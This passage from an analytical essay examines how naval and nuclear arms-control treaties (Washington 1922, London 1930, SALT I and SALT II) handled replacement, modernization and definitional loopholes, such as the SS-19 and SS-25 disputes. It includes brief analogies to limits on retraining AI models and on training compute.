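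The clause does mention aircraft carriers, but it covers "retained" ships and "existing tonnage", and it is hard to call a ship's first completion as a carrier a refit. The difference also affected what else the navy could build, because its carriers were limited to 135,000 tons in total. Two ships at 33,000 tons each left 69,000 for others, whereas two at 36,000 would have left 63,000.

### The dispute over gun elevation

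A gun's shell travels farther the higher the gun points, up to a certain angle. Thirteen American battleships dated from before navies used aircraft to see where shells landed, and their guns could rise only 15 degrees, which limited their range to about 20,000 yards. With an aircraft spotting, a ship could fire effectively at more than 30,000 yards. In November 1922 the navy's senior advisers recommended altering the guns to reach 30 degrees. They cited a Naval War College study that rated the British battle fleet 30 percent stronger than the American, partly because British guns had a longer average range.

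In January 1923 Edwin Denby, the navy secretary, told a House committee that Britain had already increased the elevation of the guns on most of its battleships. Congress voted $6.5 million on 4 March to do the same for the thirteen American ships. The British ambassador correctly denied Denby's claim the next day. Papers Past's *Naval Gun Elevations*, a report in a New Zealand newspaper archive, describes how Hughes had repeated the navy's claim in a speech and had to withdraw it. Denby held back the money and conceded, in a statement published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, that his department had exaggerated the gap in range, though a smaller one existed.

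The treaty made this sort of mistake easy. Each power had to send the others the dimensions and dates of every replacement ship, but nothing required it to report a refit, so the Americans had no official British notice to check before they acted.

Britain also objected on legal grounds. In February 1924 its embassy in Washington argued that raising the guns meant changing the mountings and turrets so extensively that the work amounted to reconstruction. That July, Arthur Ponsonby, a Foreign Office minister, confirmed in Parliament that Britain had protested to the United States and was protesting to Japan (Hansard, 1924). Fourteen months earlier, another minister had told Parliament that the government was not considering friendly representations to either country (Hansard, 1923).

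According to Papers Past, Hughes agreed with Japan that the treaty allowed the change as a minor alteration. Japan had a stake in that view, since a member of Parliament had said in 1923 that Japan too had voted money to raise its guns.

The treaty's text can be read either way. Raising the guns' elevation changes neither their calibre nor their number, and the altered turret arguably still has the same general type of mounting. If the clause forbids only the alterations it lists, the Americans were right. But its opening words forbid reconstruction for any purpose other than defence against aircraft and submarines, and longer range plainly does not serve that purpose. On that reading, the answer depends on how much work counts as reconstruction, which the treaty never defines. A rule that freezes AI models but permits their upkeep would likewise need to define how much retraining goes beyond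 upkeep.

No court or commission decided the question. The Dominion's *Gun Elevations* (April 1923) reported that the State Department considered the change lawful but expected other countries to copy it, while the navy refused to give way. Hughes took the same position in a letter to Congress in January 1925.

President Calvin Coolidge then dismissed the legal argument. "Suppose we have; suppose we haven't", he said of the right to raise the guns (Coolidge, 1925, *Excerpts of the President's News Conference*). He put the cost at $8 million, which he said was not a large sum, and pointed out that the ships would soon be obsolete. His main objection was that limits on armaments depended on public support, which he thought the work would undermine.

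The congressman behind a new bill to fund the work dropped it that month, according to Papers Past. Congress had meanwhile paid for less controversial improvements, including oil-burning engines and better protection for the six oldest battleships. In the summer of 1927 the guns still could not elevate beyond 15 degrees. The navy later increased the maximum elevation on several ships during larger refits, beginning with Oklahoma and Nevada, which Congress had authorized it to modernize that March. Political restraint had delayed the change for about four years, but the disputed wording stayed the same.

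### Where building moved

Warships of up to 10,000 tons, with guns of up to 8 inches, did not count as capital ships, and a power could build as many as it liked. An American statement of 1927, in the papers of the Office of the Historian, acknowledges that the conference had failed to agree on totals for these smaller classes. France led the opposition to limiting them, but Britain would not have accepted a tight limit on cruisers, and Japan would not have accepted one on submarines.

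Cruisers became the nearest thing to a battleship that a navy could build freely. Before the conference, American designers had considered cruisers of anything from 8,250 to 12,000 tons. Afterwards, navies treated the upper limit for each cruiser, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, as the least they could accept.

Between 1921 and 1925, the number of cruisers under construction rose from six to ten in both Britain and Japan but fell from eight to two in the United States. Congress authorized eight 10,000-ton cruisers in December 1924 and fifteen more in 1929, but by 1930 the navy had completed only two of the first eight.

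Some of this building would have happened without the treaty. Japan had authorized its cruiser programme in 1920 and largely suspended it during the conference, so its later construction partly resumed earlier plans. The ships' design is better evidence that the treaty changed what navies built, because the ships clustered at a limit that had not existed before.

The cruisers also made the agreed ratio of strength hard to interpret. The battleship limits gave the United States, Britain and Japan a ratio of 5:5:3. In 1924 W. D. Shearer, a former naval expert, claimed, according to Time, that the true ratio was 1:5:3. Navy Secretary Curtis Wilbur put it at about 4:5:3 by the tonnage of all classes of ship. Shearer was campaigning for a larger navy, and his figure looks far too low, but even by Wilbur's estimate the American navy was smaller than Britain's, despite their equal battleship limits.

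### What the London treaty changed

A conference at Geneva in 1927 failed to extend the limits to smaller ships. The same five powers met again in London in 1930, where the United States, Britain and Japan accepted total limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which closed much of the gap. The cruiser limit for the United States was above what it already had, so it required no reduction and left room for considerable expansion.

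The London treaty also extended the battleship halt just before it expired. Article 1, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, barred navies from laying down any replacement ships under the 1922 timetable from 1931 to 1936. Britain had earlier offered to lengthen the accepted life of capital ships, according to its letter in the Office of the Historian's papers. That would have raised the age at which a navy could replace a ship, whereas the ban on new keels postponed every replacement regardless of the old ship's age.

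Ship J, whose construction was due to start in 1935, therefore never replaced Mississippi. The 1922 treaty expired at the end of 1936. Of all the lettered replacements in its American, British and Japanese tables, only Britain's first two were built under it, so the timetable for scrapping and replacing battleships, the most elaborate part of the treaty, was almost untested.

### How much restraint to credit to the treaty

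The treaty ended work already under way. The American scrapping list includes 15 completed ships and 13 unfinished ones, two of which became carriers. Japan gave up six unfinished capital ships, two of which it could also convert into carriers, and eight more that it had planned but not begun. Giving up ships that navies were already building or preparing to build is stronger evidence of restraint than promising not to exceed some distant limit.

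How much the treaty restrained each country depends on what it would have built otherwise. Congress showed little appetite for finishing the American programme of 1916, and the public wanted lower spending. Japan was more likely to complete its ships. If both countries had built everything they had authorized, Japan would have come close to equality in the most modern battleships, so the treaty may have restrained Japan more than the United States. American admirals complained that the treaty gave up a clear lead, but they were comparing the treaty fleet with one that Congress would probably never have funded.

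American naval appropriations fell from $816 million in 1921 to $340 million in 1924, but the treaty was not the only cause. The country was also demobilizing after the First World War. Congress was equally reluctant to pay for cruisers, which the treaty let it build in any number, so much of the saving reflects Congress's own frugality.

Historians, including Harold and Margaret Sprout, have generally credited the treaty with easing the naval rivalry that followed the war. Nicholas Roosevelt, a journalist who had covered the conference, disagreed in 1928. He thought the calm in the Pacific was superficial and the antagonisms beneath it were only dormant. Both judgments can be right if the treaty could limit competition only while governments already wanted less of it. Coolidge had said much the same about the guns, and Japan's 1934 decision to end the treaty is more consistent with this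 view than with a fault in the treaty's tables.

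## One-for-one replacement under a freeze: the 1972 missile agreement

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of launchers for their long-range nuclear missiles. Each country could still put better missiles in the launchers it had, and it could add launchers on new submarines if it gave up the same number of older ones. The naval treaty had scheduled replacements ship by ship, but this agreement left the timing to each government.

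Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the agreement, along with a treaty limiting missile defences, in Moscow at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The Interim Agreement got its name because it was to last only five years, while negotiators worked on a fuller treaty, SALT II.

### What the freeze covered

A launcher is the silo or submarine tube that holds and fires a missile. The *Interim Agreement* (1972), as published by the Federation of American Scientists, barred the United States and the Soviet Union from starting to build additional fixed launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) after 1 July 1972. ICBMs are land-based missiles that can reach one country from the other. The agreement also limited submarine launchers to the number already operational or under construction, plus any replacements.

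American planners switched from limiting missiles to limiting launchers in about 1966 because their intelligence agencies could monitor launchers more easily. Sidney Graybeal, a former American member of the commission that handled disputes, explained this in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). Each country checked the other with its own satellites and similar equipment, since neither had a right to inspect the other's bases.

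Article IV permitted "modernization and replacement" of missiles and launchers, subject to the other limits. The agreement did not limit accuracy, bombers or the number of warheads. Replacing a one-warhead missile with a five-warhead missile would therefore put five times as many warheads in the same silo. The Department of Defense's *SALT II*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, explains that the United States accepted fewer launchers than the Soviet Union because it led in warheads and accuracy. The Soviet Union could catch up in both without breaking the freeze, and the history concludes that the freedom to modernize made the arms race worse.

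The freeze also covered launchers that were not yet operational. The agreement credited the Soviet Union with 740 submarine launchers, but the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* estimated that only 516 were operational on 1 October 1972. The gap of 224 launchers is 30 percent of the baseline. Some of it may exist because the CIA and the negotiators counted different things, but much of it was presumably launchers on submarines still in the shipyards. The agreement let both countries finish launchers they had already begun, unlike the naval treaty, which had made its signatories give up most of their unfinished battleships.

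Even counting silos required some judgment. In 1973 American intelligence found the Soviet Union building silos of a new design at its missile bases, which would have broken the freeze if they were for ICBMs. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critical study from a conservative think tank, put the number at about 150 and said their doors and suspension equipment resembled those of a launcher. The Soviet Union replied that the silos were protected launch-control posts. The United States accepted this in early 1977, after gathering more intelligence. The Heritage Foundation still worried that the silos could be converted, though it thought it implausible that the Soviet Union would install 150 illegal missiles where satellites could see the work.

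### The exchange of old launchers for new

A protocol to the agreement set the baselines and ceilings for submarine launchers. The land-based figures below come from the Pentagon's history, and the table assumes that every launcher given up was in a silo.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Submarine launchers, baseline | 740 | 656 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 950 | 710 |
| New launchers allowed, and old ones to give up | 210 | 54 |
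| Increase over the baseline | 28% | 8% |
| Land-based launchers at the start | 1,618 | 1,054 |
| Land-based launchers after a full exchange | 1,408 | 1,000 |
| Total before and after | 2,358 | 1,710 |

The protocol sets the American ceiling at 710, although the Pentagon's history gives it as 744. Aerospace Corporation (2021) confirms the lower figure and adds that the United States could reach it by replacing 54 older ICBM launchers.

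The launcher a country gave up had to belong to an ICBM type deployed before 1964 or to an older submarine. A country could trade an old silo for a submarine tube, but not an old submarine for a new silo.

The protocol also limited the number of modern submarines, to 62 for the Soviet Union and 44 for the United States. The American baseline was 41 submarines with 16 launch tubes each. Three more of the same design would have brought the total to 704 launchers, six below the American limit, so the navy could use the last six only by building larger submarines.

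A full exchange kept the total number of launchers the same but changed the force considerably. If the CIA's count is comparable with the protocol's, the Soviet Union could increase its working submarine launchers by 84 percent during the freeze, from 516 to 950.

That increase was not necessarily bad for the United States. American officials valued their own submarine missiles because these would survive a surprise attack and could be used to retaliate. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense from 1973, thought the missiles were too inaccurate and their warheads too weak to destroy silos. If Soviet submarine missiles had similar limitations, moving launchers from land to sea made the Soviet force harder to destroy but less useful for striking first. The one-for-one rule treated the old and new launchers as equal, although they differed in age, vulnerability and probable use.

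### The SS-19

The American negotiators most wanted to limit large Soviet missiles. The largest, the SS-9, was the only Soviet missile in 1972 that could threaten the silos of Minuteman, the main American ICBM. Article II therefore barred both countries from converting launchers for "light" ICBMs, or for types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it did not define "light" or "heavy."

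The United States had proposed defining heavy ICBMs by volume, but the Soviet Union refused. On the last day of the talks, the American delegation announced that the United States would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side, the 69-cubic-metre Soviet SS-11.

The Soviet Union then began replacing SS-11s with a new missile, the SS-19, which had a volume of about 100 cubic metres, according to the Heritage Foundation. The SS-19 was 45 percent larger, which made it heavy by the American definition, so installing it in an SS-11 silo would have been a forbidden conversion. However, nothing in the text that both governments had signed classified it as heavy.

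The Soviet Union first tested the SS-19 in April 1973, but the United States did not complain until early 1975. Raymond McCrory of the CIA told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that analysts had needed time to work out the missile's volume. Officials in Washington then debated how to raise the matter. The Soviet Union held that the agreement did not need to define a heavy missile and that its delegation had never accepted the American definition. The State Department conceded that the SS-19 did not violate the agreement, and said it had complained to stress how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered.

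During the talks, a Soviet adviser had told an American adviser that the Soviet Union would build a missile about halfway in size between the SS-11 and the SS-9. Graybeal said this was not an official statement, but that the Americans clearly knew new missiles were coming and that they would probably be larger. He thought the Soviets had refused the volume limit because they already knew the size of the SS-19.

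Members of Congress had reason to feel misled, because some official explanations in 1972 had suggested that the unilateral statement would help control heavy missiles. When Graybeal later briefed Congress, someone asked him whether the SS-19 violated the agreement "as presented to Congress", even if it did not violate the agreement itself. He answered that a presentation to Congress can explain a text but cannot change what the text requires of the other country.

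The Soviet Union had also made a unilateral statement, claiming the right to more submarines if America's NATO allies enlarged their own missile fleets. The United States rejected that statement twice, so it could hardly insist that its own unilateral statement defining a heavy missile was binding.

A unilateral statement could help the other side. The United States had announced that it would not object to certain radars if they were used only to support missile tests. When it later complained about a Soviet air-defence radar tracking missiles, the Soviet Union cited that exemption. Graybeal thought the statement might have hurt the United States.

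The size of the SS-19 mattered because a larger missile can generally carry more or larger warheads. Many Americans feared that the Soviet Union could destroy the Minuteman force in a surprise attack. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) reports a common claim from the late 1970s that 210 of the 1,400 Soviet ICBMs could destroy about 90 percent of America's. But American submarines and bombers could still have destroyed more than 70 percent of the Soviet economy. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had considered such an attack extremely unlikely in 1972, and the Air Force thought the danger to Minuteman was grossly exaggerated. The SS-19 shows that the freeze failed to limit missile size, but it is weaker evidence that the United States had become unsafe.

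SALT II, which the two countries signed in 1979 but the Senate never approved, settled the definition of a heavy missile in the Soviet Union's favour. Under the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, an ICBM was heavy if it exceeded the heaviest light ICBM then deployed in either launch-weight (its total weight at launch) or throw-weight (the weight of warheads, dispensing devices and decoys it could carry). The heaviest light ICBM was the SS-19, which the United States had called heavy, so it became the upper limit for light missiles. A separate five-percent test determined when a missile counted as new.

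This definition still contained no figures. The United States announced that it would treat the limits for its own new missile as a launch-weight of 90,000 kilograms and a throw-weight of 3,600 kilograms. The Soviet Union said nothing. Senator John Glenn complained that his government was relying for a second time on a unilateral statement about the same missile. Graybeal warned the committee not to take the Soviet silence for agreement, though he thought the announcement would help the United States defend its missile if the Soviet Union objected.

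### The limit on silo growth

The negotiators had also tried to limit missiles through the size of their silos. Both countries agreed not to increase silo dimensions "significantly" when they modernized. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, said this meant no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, confirmed it.

Both countries agreed on this limit, though not on the definition of a heavy missile. But it was unclear whether the maximum was 10 percent or 15, and whether a country could enlarge a silo's diameter, its depth or both. A silo is roughly a cylinder, so its volume is proportional to its depth times the square of its diameter. The table gives the new volume as a multiple of the old one.

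| Dimensions enlarged | By 10 percent | By 15 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Depth only | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| Diameter only | 1.10² = 1.21 | 1.15² = 1.32 |
| Diameter and depth | 1.10³ = 1.33 | 1.15³ = 1.52 |

Depending on how the agreement was read, a country could increase a silo's volume by as little as 10 percent or as much as 52 percent. Paul Nitze, a member of the American delegation, told Congress in 1972 that the negotiations allowed a 15 percent increase in either depth or diameter, or possibly some combination, but not 15 percent in both. The Heritage Foundation warned that the wording could permit the 52 percent increase. It also wrote that enlarging either dimension alone could add nearly 30 percent to the volume. That is roughly right for diameter, but enlarging the depth alone could add only about 15 percent.

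SALT II replaced the disputed percentage with a 32 percent cap on increases to a silo's original internal volume, whether through diameter, depth or both. Widening a silo by 15 percent would use almost all of that increase, so the cap ruled out the most generous reading of the 1972 limit. But it allowed a country to make a silo 32 percent deeper without widening it, which no reading of the earlier limit would have allowed. A country that enlarged both dimensions by the same percentage could add only 9.7 percent to each.

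The word "original" also prevents repeated increases. Without it, a country could widen a silo by 15 percent, then by another 15 percent of the new diameter, and end up with 1.75 times the original volume. "Present dimensions" in the 1972 statement probably meant the dimensions on the day of signature, but a government could have argued that it meant the dimensions before each change.

None of these readings would have stopped the SS-19. American intelligence did not find that the Soviet Union had enlarged its silos by more than the permitted 10 to 15 percent. According to Graybeal, the silo limit was meant to keep an SS-9 out of an SS-11 silo, which it did, and nobody should have expected it to keep out the SS-19.

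A missile can grow more than its silo because it does not fill the silo. In a conventional launch, the engines fire inside the silo, so the missile needs space around it for the exhaust. A cold launch uses compressed gas to push the missile out first. Colin Gray, a defence analyst quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that this could increase a silo's usable diameter by up to 50 percent, which would allow a missile of the same length to have up to 2.25 times the volume. The SS-19 used a conventional launch, so other missiles could still exploit this larger gap in the silo limit. Fixed limits on the computing used to train AI models leave similar room for growth.

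### Late dismantling in 1976

For the exchange to work, the two countries had to agree when a new launcher began to count and when an old one stopped counting. They agreed to start dismantling the old launchers when the replacement submarine began sea trials. In July 1974 they added detailed procedures and a four-month deadline for finishing. For example, if a submarine with 16 tubes began its trials on 1 March, its owner had to start dismantling 16 older launchers that day and finish by 1 July.

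The procedures were secret at the Soviet Union's request, but Graybeal told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that they were meant to ensure that restoring an old launcher would take longer than building a new one. The United States had no launchers to dismantle at the time, so it could propose strict rules without burdening itself, and it got about 80 percent of what it first asked for.

The Soviet Union passed its baseline of 740 submarine launchers in 1975. American intelligence expected the Soviets to report six launchers above the baseline, but they reported 23, and American analysts then confirmed that figure. Exceeding the baseline did not violate the agreement, because the Soviet Union had already begun dismantling 34 older launchers.

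By early 1976, however, the Soviet Union had 51 launchers to dismantle and had missed the deadline for 41 of them. The United States decided to complain, but the Soviet Union admitted the delay first and attributed it to technical problems. It promised to finish dismantling the launchers by 1 June and accepted an American demand that no more submarines with replacement launchers begin sea trials until it had finished. According to a State Department report of July 1979, the Soviet Union met both conditions.

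Jack Anderson, a newspaper columnist, gave a harsher account in September 1979. He wrote that the Soviet Union had dismantled only 9 of 50 launchers by March 1976, which leaves the same 41. But he wrote that it did not finish until October and had lied about meeting the June date. Graybeal denied that the Soviet Union had ever had too many working launchers. About the schedule, he testified only that it "did eventually get back" on track. The published transcript omits what he said next, so his testimony does not settle whether the work ended in June or October.

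The American officials at the hearing also differed on what the Soviet Union had violated. McCrory said it had missed a deadline in the procedures, but that there was no evidence it had broken the agreement, which limited working launchers. Senator Edmund Muskie asked whether the procedures defined what the agreement required, so that missing the deadline was at least a technical breach of the agreement. McCrory left that question to the lawyers. Graybeal replied that the procedures were as binding as any other international agreement and called the delay a clear violation of them, the only one he knew of.

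The delay mattered little militarily if the old launchers could no longer fire. SALT II nevertheless set a stricter rule, under which a weapon would count until its owner had dismantled or destroyed it by the agreed procedures, even if it was in storage. The 41 late launchers would have counted towards the Soviet total under that rule.

There were also arguments over when a new launcher began to count. In 1978 the Heritage Foundation reported that the Soviet Union had 64 modern missile submarines, two above its limit. The Carter administration replied that the extra submarines did not count because they had not yet begun sea trials.

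The Soviet Union questioned the status of 177 American launchers for obsolete Atlas and Titan I missiles. The United States had taken them out of service by the end of 1966, but some were still largely intact. The United States argued that the dismantling rules did not apply to launchers retired before the agreement, and provided information to show that nobody could reactivate them quickly. SALT II later exempted these launchers. Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, admitted to the senators that his country had never dismantled them as rigorously as the later procedures required.

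### The Standing Consultative Commission

The two governments discussed these disputes in the Standing Consultative Commission, which they set up in December 1972. Each appointed a commissioner and a deputy, who met in Geneva at least twice a year. The commission had no neutral member to decide cases, so it could settle a dispute only if both governments agreed. It could discuss "ambiguous" situations as well as violations, so a government could ask about something suspicious without making an accusation.

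Its meetings were private unless both commissioners agreed otherwise. Buchheim thought this made the discussions more candid, and the Soviet admission of late dismantling gives his view some support. Howard Stoertz, an American intelligence official, told the senators that the admission must have been difficult and would have needed approval from the highest Soviet leaders. A public dispute might have made it harder. But secrecy also made it difficult to reassure the American public. Muskie pointed out that people tend to believe a specific accusation, such as Anderson's, when officials answer it only with general assurances.

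Buchheim claimed that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet Union had stopped the practice or later information had removed the concern. The SS-19 does not fit this claim well, because the Soviet Union kept the missile and the commission stopped discussing it because the SALT II negotiators had taken over the question. Buchheim was also defending the commission's record while the administration he served was asking the Senate to approve SALT II.

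The late launchers are better evidence than the SS-19 case that the commission could work. Both governments had accepted a deadline and could count the launchers that missed it, so the Americans could point to a specific obligation, whereas in the SS-19 case they had only their own definition.

Graybeal agreed that clear definitions were essential, but he warned that too much precision can help a country design around a limit. His example was the companion treaty's ban on testing air-defence equipment against long-range missiles. With exact figures for what counted as a test, the Soviet Union could have known how far it could go, whereas general wording left the United States free to challenge anything suspicious. The general wording worked fairly well for the radar, since the Soviet Union stopped the suspicious tracking soon after the United States complained. The wording that applied to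 the SS-19 was also general, but the Soviet Union kept deploying the missile despite a US complaint.

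## A percentage test for a new missile: SALT II and START

The 1972 freeze let each country replace its missiles without specifying how much a replacement could differ from the old one, and the SS-19 dispute followed. SALT II, which Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed in June 1979, tried a numerical test. A land-based missile counted as a new type if it differed from existing ones by more than five percent in any of several measurements, and each country could have only one new type.

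According to The Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), the Carter administration first proposed banning all new types of missile, but the Soviet Union refused. Allowing each side one new type left room for the MX, a large missile the United States was already planning, and for one Soviet missile with either a single warhead or several. Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, later called the restriction only "a gesture" toward the limits on quality that the United States had wanted.

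### The five-percent rule

Article IV of the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) bars each country from flight-testing or deploying new types of ICBM, except for one new light type. New types are judged against the ICBMs that had flown by 1 May 1979, and an agreed statement lists the features to compare.

| Feature | Difference that makes a missile new |
|---|---|
| Number of stages (the rocket sections that burn in turn) | Any |
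| Propellant of any stage, liquid or solid | Any |
| Length | More than 5% |
| Largest diameter | More than 5% |
| Launch-weight | More than 5% |
| Throw-weight | More than 5% |

One such difference, whether an increase or a reduction, is enough to make a missile new. However, a country could fly an existing missile with fewer warheads or decoys and correspondingly less propellant, even if that cut its weight by more than five percent.

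The test compared a missile's measurements with those of existing missiles and ignored whether it was derived from one of them. A missile designed from scratch counted as a modification if it matched an existing missile closely enough.

A country also could not test an existing type of missile with more warheads than that type had already carried in a test. If an existing type carried a single warhead and a device to aim it, the warhead had to make up at least half of the throw-weight. Otherwise a country could build a missile with one small warhead and ample spare capacity, then add more warheads later.

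The one permitted new type had no measurements from 1979, so the treaty set its baseline during testing. The number of stages and the propellants could not change after the first launch. Designers could change the missile's dimensions and weights until the 25th launch or the last launch before deployment, whichever came first. After that, each measurement had to stay within five percent of its value at that launch.

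If the missile on the 25th launch had a throw-weight of 2,000 kilograms, later missiles of that type could have anything from 1,900 to 2,100. Over the last twelve launches of the series, no value could differ from any other by more than ten percent, which limited how much room a country could gain by flying an unusually large missile on the 25th. If the other eleven missiles had throw-weights of 2,000 kilograms, the 25th could have no more than 2,200.

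### An invented missile

Suppose a country flew a missile with three solid-fuel stages before May 1979. It was 20 metres long and 2 metres wide, weighed 50,000 kilograms at launch and had a throw-weight of 1,000 kilograms. The country now considers several changes to it, each on its own.

| Change | Difference in a listed feature | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Better guidance of the same weight, which halves the average miss | None | Existing type |
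| Launch from a truck instead of a silo | None | Existing type |
| Length increased to 20.8 metres | 4% | Existing type |
| Throw-weight increased to 1,050 kilograms | 5% | Existing type |
| Throw-weight increased to 1,060 kilograms | 6% | New type |
| Liquid fuel in the third stage | Propellant | New type |
| Fewer decoys, which cuts throw-weight to 900 kilograms | 10% | Existing type, under the exception |
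| A lighter warhead, which cuts throw-weight to 900 kilograms | 10% | New type |

Better guidance might do more for the missile's military value than any other change in the table, and the test ignores it.

The country could also combine permitted changes. Making the missile five percent longer and five percent wider would increase its volume by about 16 percent (1.05³ = 1.158). But the launch-weight could still grow by only five percent, so the country could not fill all the extra space with fuel. Limiting several measurements made the test harder to exploit than limiting only one.

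If the country raises the throw-weight by four percent in each successive version, the result depends on whether each version is compared with the original missile or with the previous version.

| Version | Throw-weight in kilograms | Increase over the original | Fixed baseline | Moving baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,040 | 4% | Existing type | Existing type |
| Second | 1,082 | 8% | New type | Existing type |
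| Fifth | 1,217 | 22% | New type | Existing type |
| Tenth | 1,480 | 48% | New type | Existing type |
| Eighteenth | 2,026 | 103% | New type | Existing type |

With a moving baseline, the country could double the missile's throw-weight without it ever counting as a new type. SALT II avoided this by fixing the baseline in 1979, and any percentage rule for retrained AI models would also have to fix its baseline. But a fixed baseline works only if both countries know the old missile's measurements, and they disagreed about those of the SS-13, an old Soviet ICBM.

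### Why the United States called the SS-25 a second new type

The Soviet Union first tested the SS-24, an ICBM with ten warheads, in October 1982. In February 1983 it first tested the SS-25, a small solid-fuel ICBM with one warhead that a truck could carry and launch. Timbie (1985) records in a State Department memorandum, *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25*, that the Soviet Union declared the SS-24 its one new type and described the SS-25 as a modernization of the SS-13, a single-warhead missile from the 1960s. The United States disputed that the SS-25 was a modernization because its throw-weight differed from the SS-13's.

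The American accusation became firmer as testing continued. In 1983 a presidential advisory committee called the evidence "somewhat ambiguous" and the violation probable, according to Everard's *The SCC and the First Reagan Administration*, a study of the Standing Consultative Commission, which handled such disputes. In October 1985 Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense, confirmed that the Soviet Union was deploying the missile and called it an "unquestionable violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges*. A White House directive that December, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), claimed "convincing evidence" from nearly three years of tests. By June 1986 Weinberger counted 72 deployed SS-25s.

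According to Everard, the administration estimated that the new missile had about 90 percent more throw-weight than the SS-13, but The Washington Post reported that the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency put the difference at 50 percent. Even the lower estimate was ten times the permitted margin.

The Soviet Union published no weights. In June 1986 Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet army's chief of staff, said that the United States had underestimated the throw-weight of the SS-13 and overestimated that of the SS-25. A Soviet official complained that the Americans had left out the SS-13's warhead guidance device and its "means to overcome ABM defence", meaning decoys and similar equipment. According to Everard, the Soviet position was that the Americans had also counted an instrument package that the SS-25 carried only in tests.

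The treaty's definition of throw-weight gives this argument some support, because it includes aiming devices and decoys as well as warheads. Any guidance device or decoys on the SS-13 that met the definition counted. The definition does not list test instruments, although someone could argue that they stood in for equipment an operational missile would carry.

The weight of these items therefore mattered a great deal. If the SS-13's throw-weight is set at 100 units by the American count, the SS-25's is 190. If 30 of the SS-25's units were test instruments (an invented figure), its throw-weight without them would be 160. The SS-13's true throw-weight would then have to be at least 152 units for the SS-25 to fall within five percent of it, which means the equipment left out of the American count would have to weigh about half as much as everything included in it.

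With the arms control agency's estimate of 50 percent, the same deduction lowers the SS-25's throw-weight from 150 units to 120. The SS-13 would then need a true throw-weight of only about 114, so the Soviet explanation would require just 14 units of omitted equipment. The SS-25 looked like a clear violation under both American estimates, but the Soviet explanation was far more plausible under the agency's.

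The United States also charged that even if the SS-25 was an existing type, its warhead had to make up at least half of its throw-weight, and the administration estimated the share at about 45 percent. Whether the test instruments counted toward throw-weight could be enough to decide this charge. Subtracting an instrument package equal to a tenth of the throw-weight would raise the warhead's share to 50 percent. It would also reduce the SS-25's throw-weight from 190 units to 171, still far above the American figure for the SS-13.

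### The encrypted test data

A missile under test radios data, known as telemetry, to the ground on some 40 to 60 channels. The United States and the Soviet Union intercepted each other's telemetry, and the United States used it to estimate throw-weight. The Soviet Union had encrypted some of its channels since the mid-1970s.

American negotiators thought the Soviet Union would never accept a complete ban on encryption, so they did not seek one. SALT II banned encryption only where it impeded verification of the treaty, and American officials conceded that deciding when it did was a "judgment call". According to The Washington Post, the Soviet Union sharply increased encryption around 1981 and used it most extensively on the SS-25. Earle thought the Soviet Union was responding to the United States' announcement that it would not ratify the treaty, though he called this a subjective view.

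When the United States complained, the Soviet Union asked which channels the Americans needed. Everard points out that an answer would have revealed how the Americans checked Soviet missiles and helped the Soviet Union evade those checks. The Soviet Union could have avoided the problem by disclosing the weights, but did not. The commission made no progress on the SS-25. The Americans apparently just demanded an end to the programme, and the Soviets provided no details of the SS-13's guidance device or of the decoys, which the Americans had never detected.

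The less telemetry the Americans could read because of encryption, the stronger their case that the Soviet Union was impeding verification. But encryption also made their estimate of the SS-25's throw-weight less certain, so it was harder to prove that the missile exceeded the five-percent limit. A Stanford research group found a small chance that the SS-25 was within the limit and that the apparent excess came from measurement or statistical error.

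### Later judgments of the SS-25

The Stanford group thought each government had a reasonable case, because the treaty's literal wording supported one side and its evident purpose supported the other. George Shultz, the secretary of state, partly conceded this on television when he said there were questions about whether the SS-25 fitted the treaty's language "in a purely technical sense". Staff at the Arms Control Association, an American group that supports such agreements, said the administration's case would remain weak until it explained why it counted the SS-25's instruments but not the SS-13's additional devices.

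According to Weapons and Warfare, a military-history website and a fairly weak source, the Soviet designation RT-2PM made the SS-25 look like a successor to the SS-13, or RT-2P, when it was derived from the SS-16, or Temp-2S. The Soviet Union had promised in SALT II not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16. If the website is right about the derivation, the Soviet Union could hardly have acknowledged the SS-25's real origin. But a missile's origin did not matter under the treaty, so this bears more on Soviet candour than on compliance.

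The SS-25 probably did exceed the five percent margin, though the administration presented the violation as certain. The published estimates, all American, put the difference well above five percent, and the Soviet Union, the only government that knew the weights, released no figures during the dispute to refute them. Its silence is only moderate evidence, because it kept the specifications of its other missiles secret too.

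The extra throw-weight also had little military importance. Everard cites the analyst Duffy, who argued that the Soviet Union could have kept the warhead within the SS-13's limits and lost only a little explosive power, which better accuracy would have more than offset. The SS-25 was valuable mainly because it was mobile, which made it hard to destroy in a surprise attack. A compliant SS-25 would have had the same advantage, since the test did not cover the launcher.

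### The end of American adherence

The Senate never approved SALT II, but in 1982 Ronald Reagan decided that the United States would not undercut it as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The treaty would have expired at the end of 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. to Honor Terms of SALT II Pact After It Expires* reported that the United States would keep observing it after that.

On 27 May 1986 Reagan ended the policy in a statement (Reagan Library, 1986). He also decided to dismantle two old missile submarines, which kept the United States in "technical compliance" for some months (Los Angeles Times, 1986). On 28 November the United States deployed its 131st bomber equipped with long-range cruise missiles and exceeded SALT II's combined ceiling of 1,320 for such bombers and multiple-warhead missiles.

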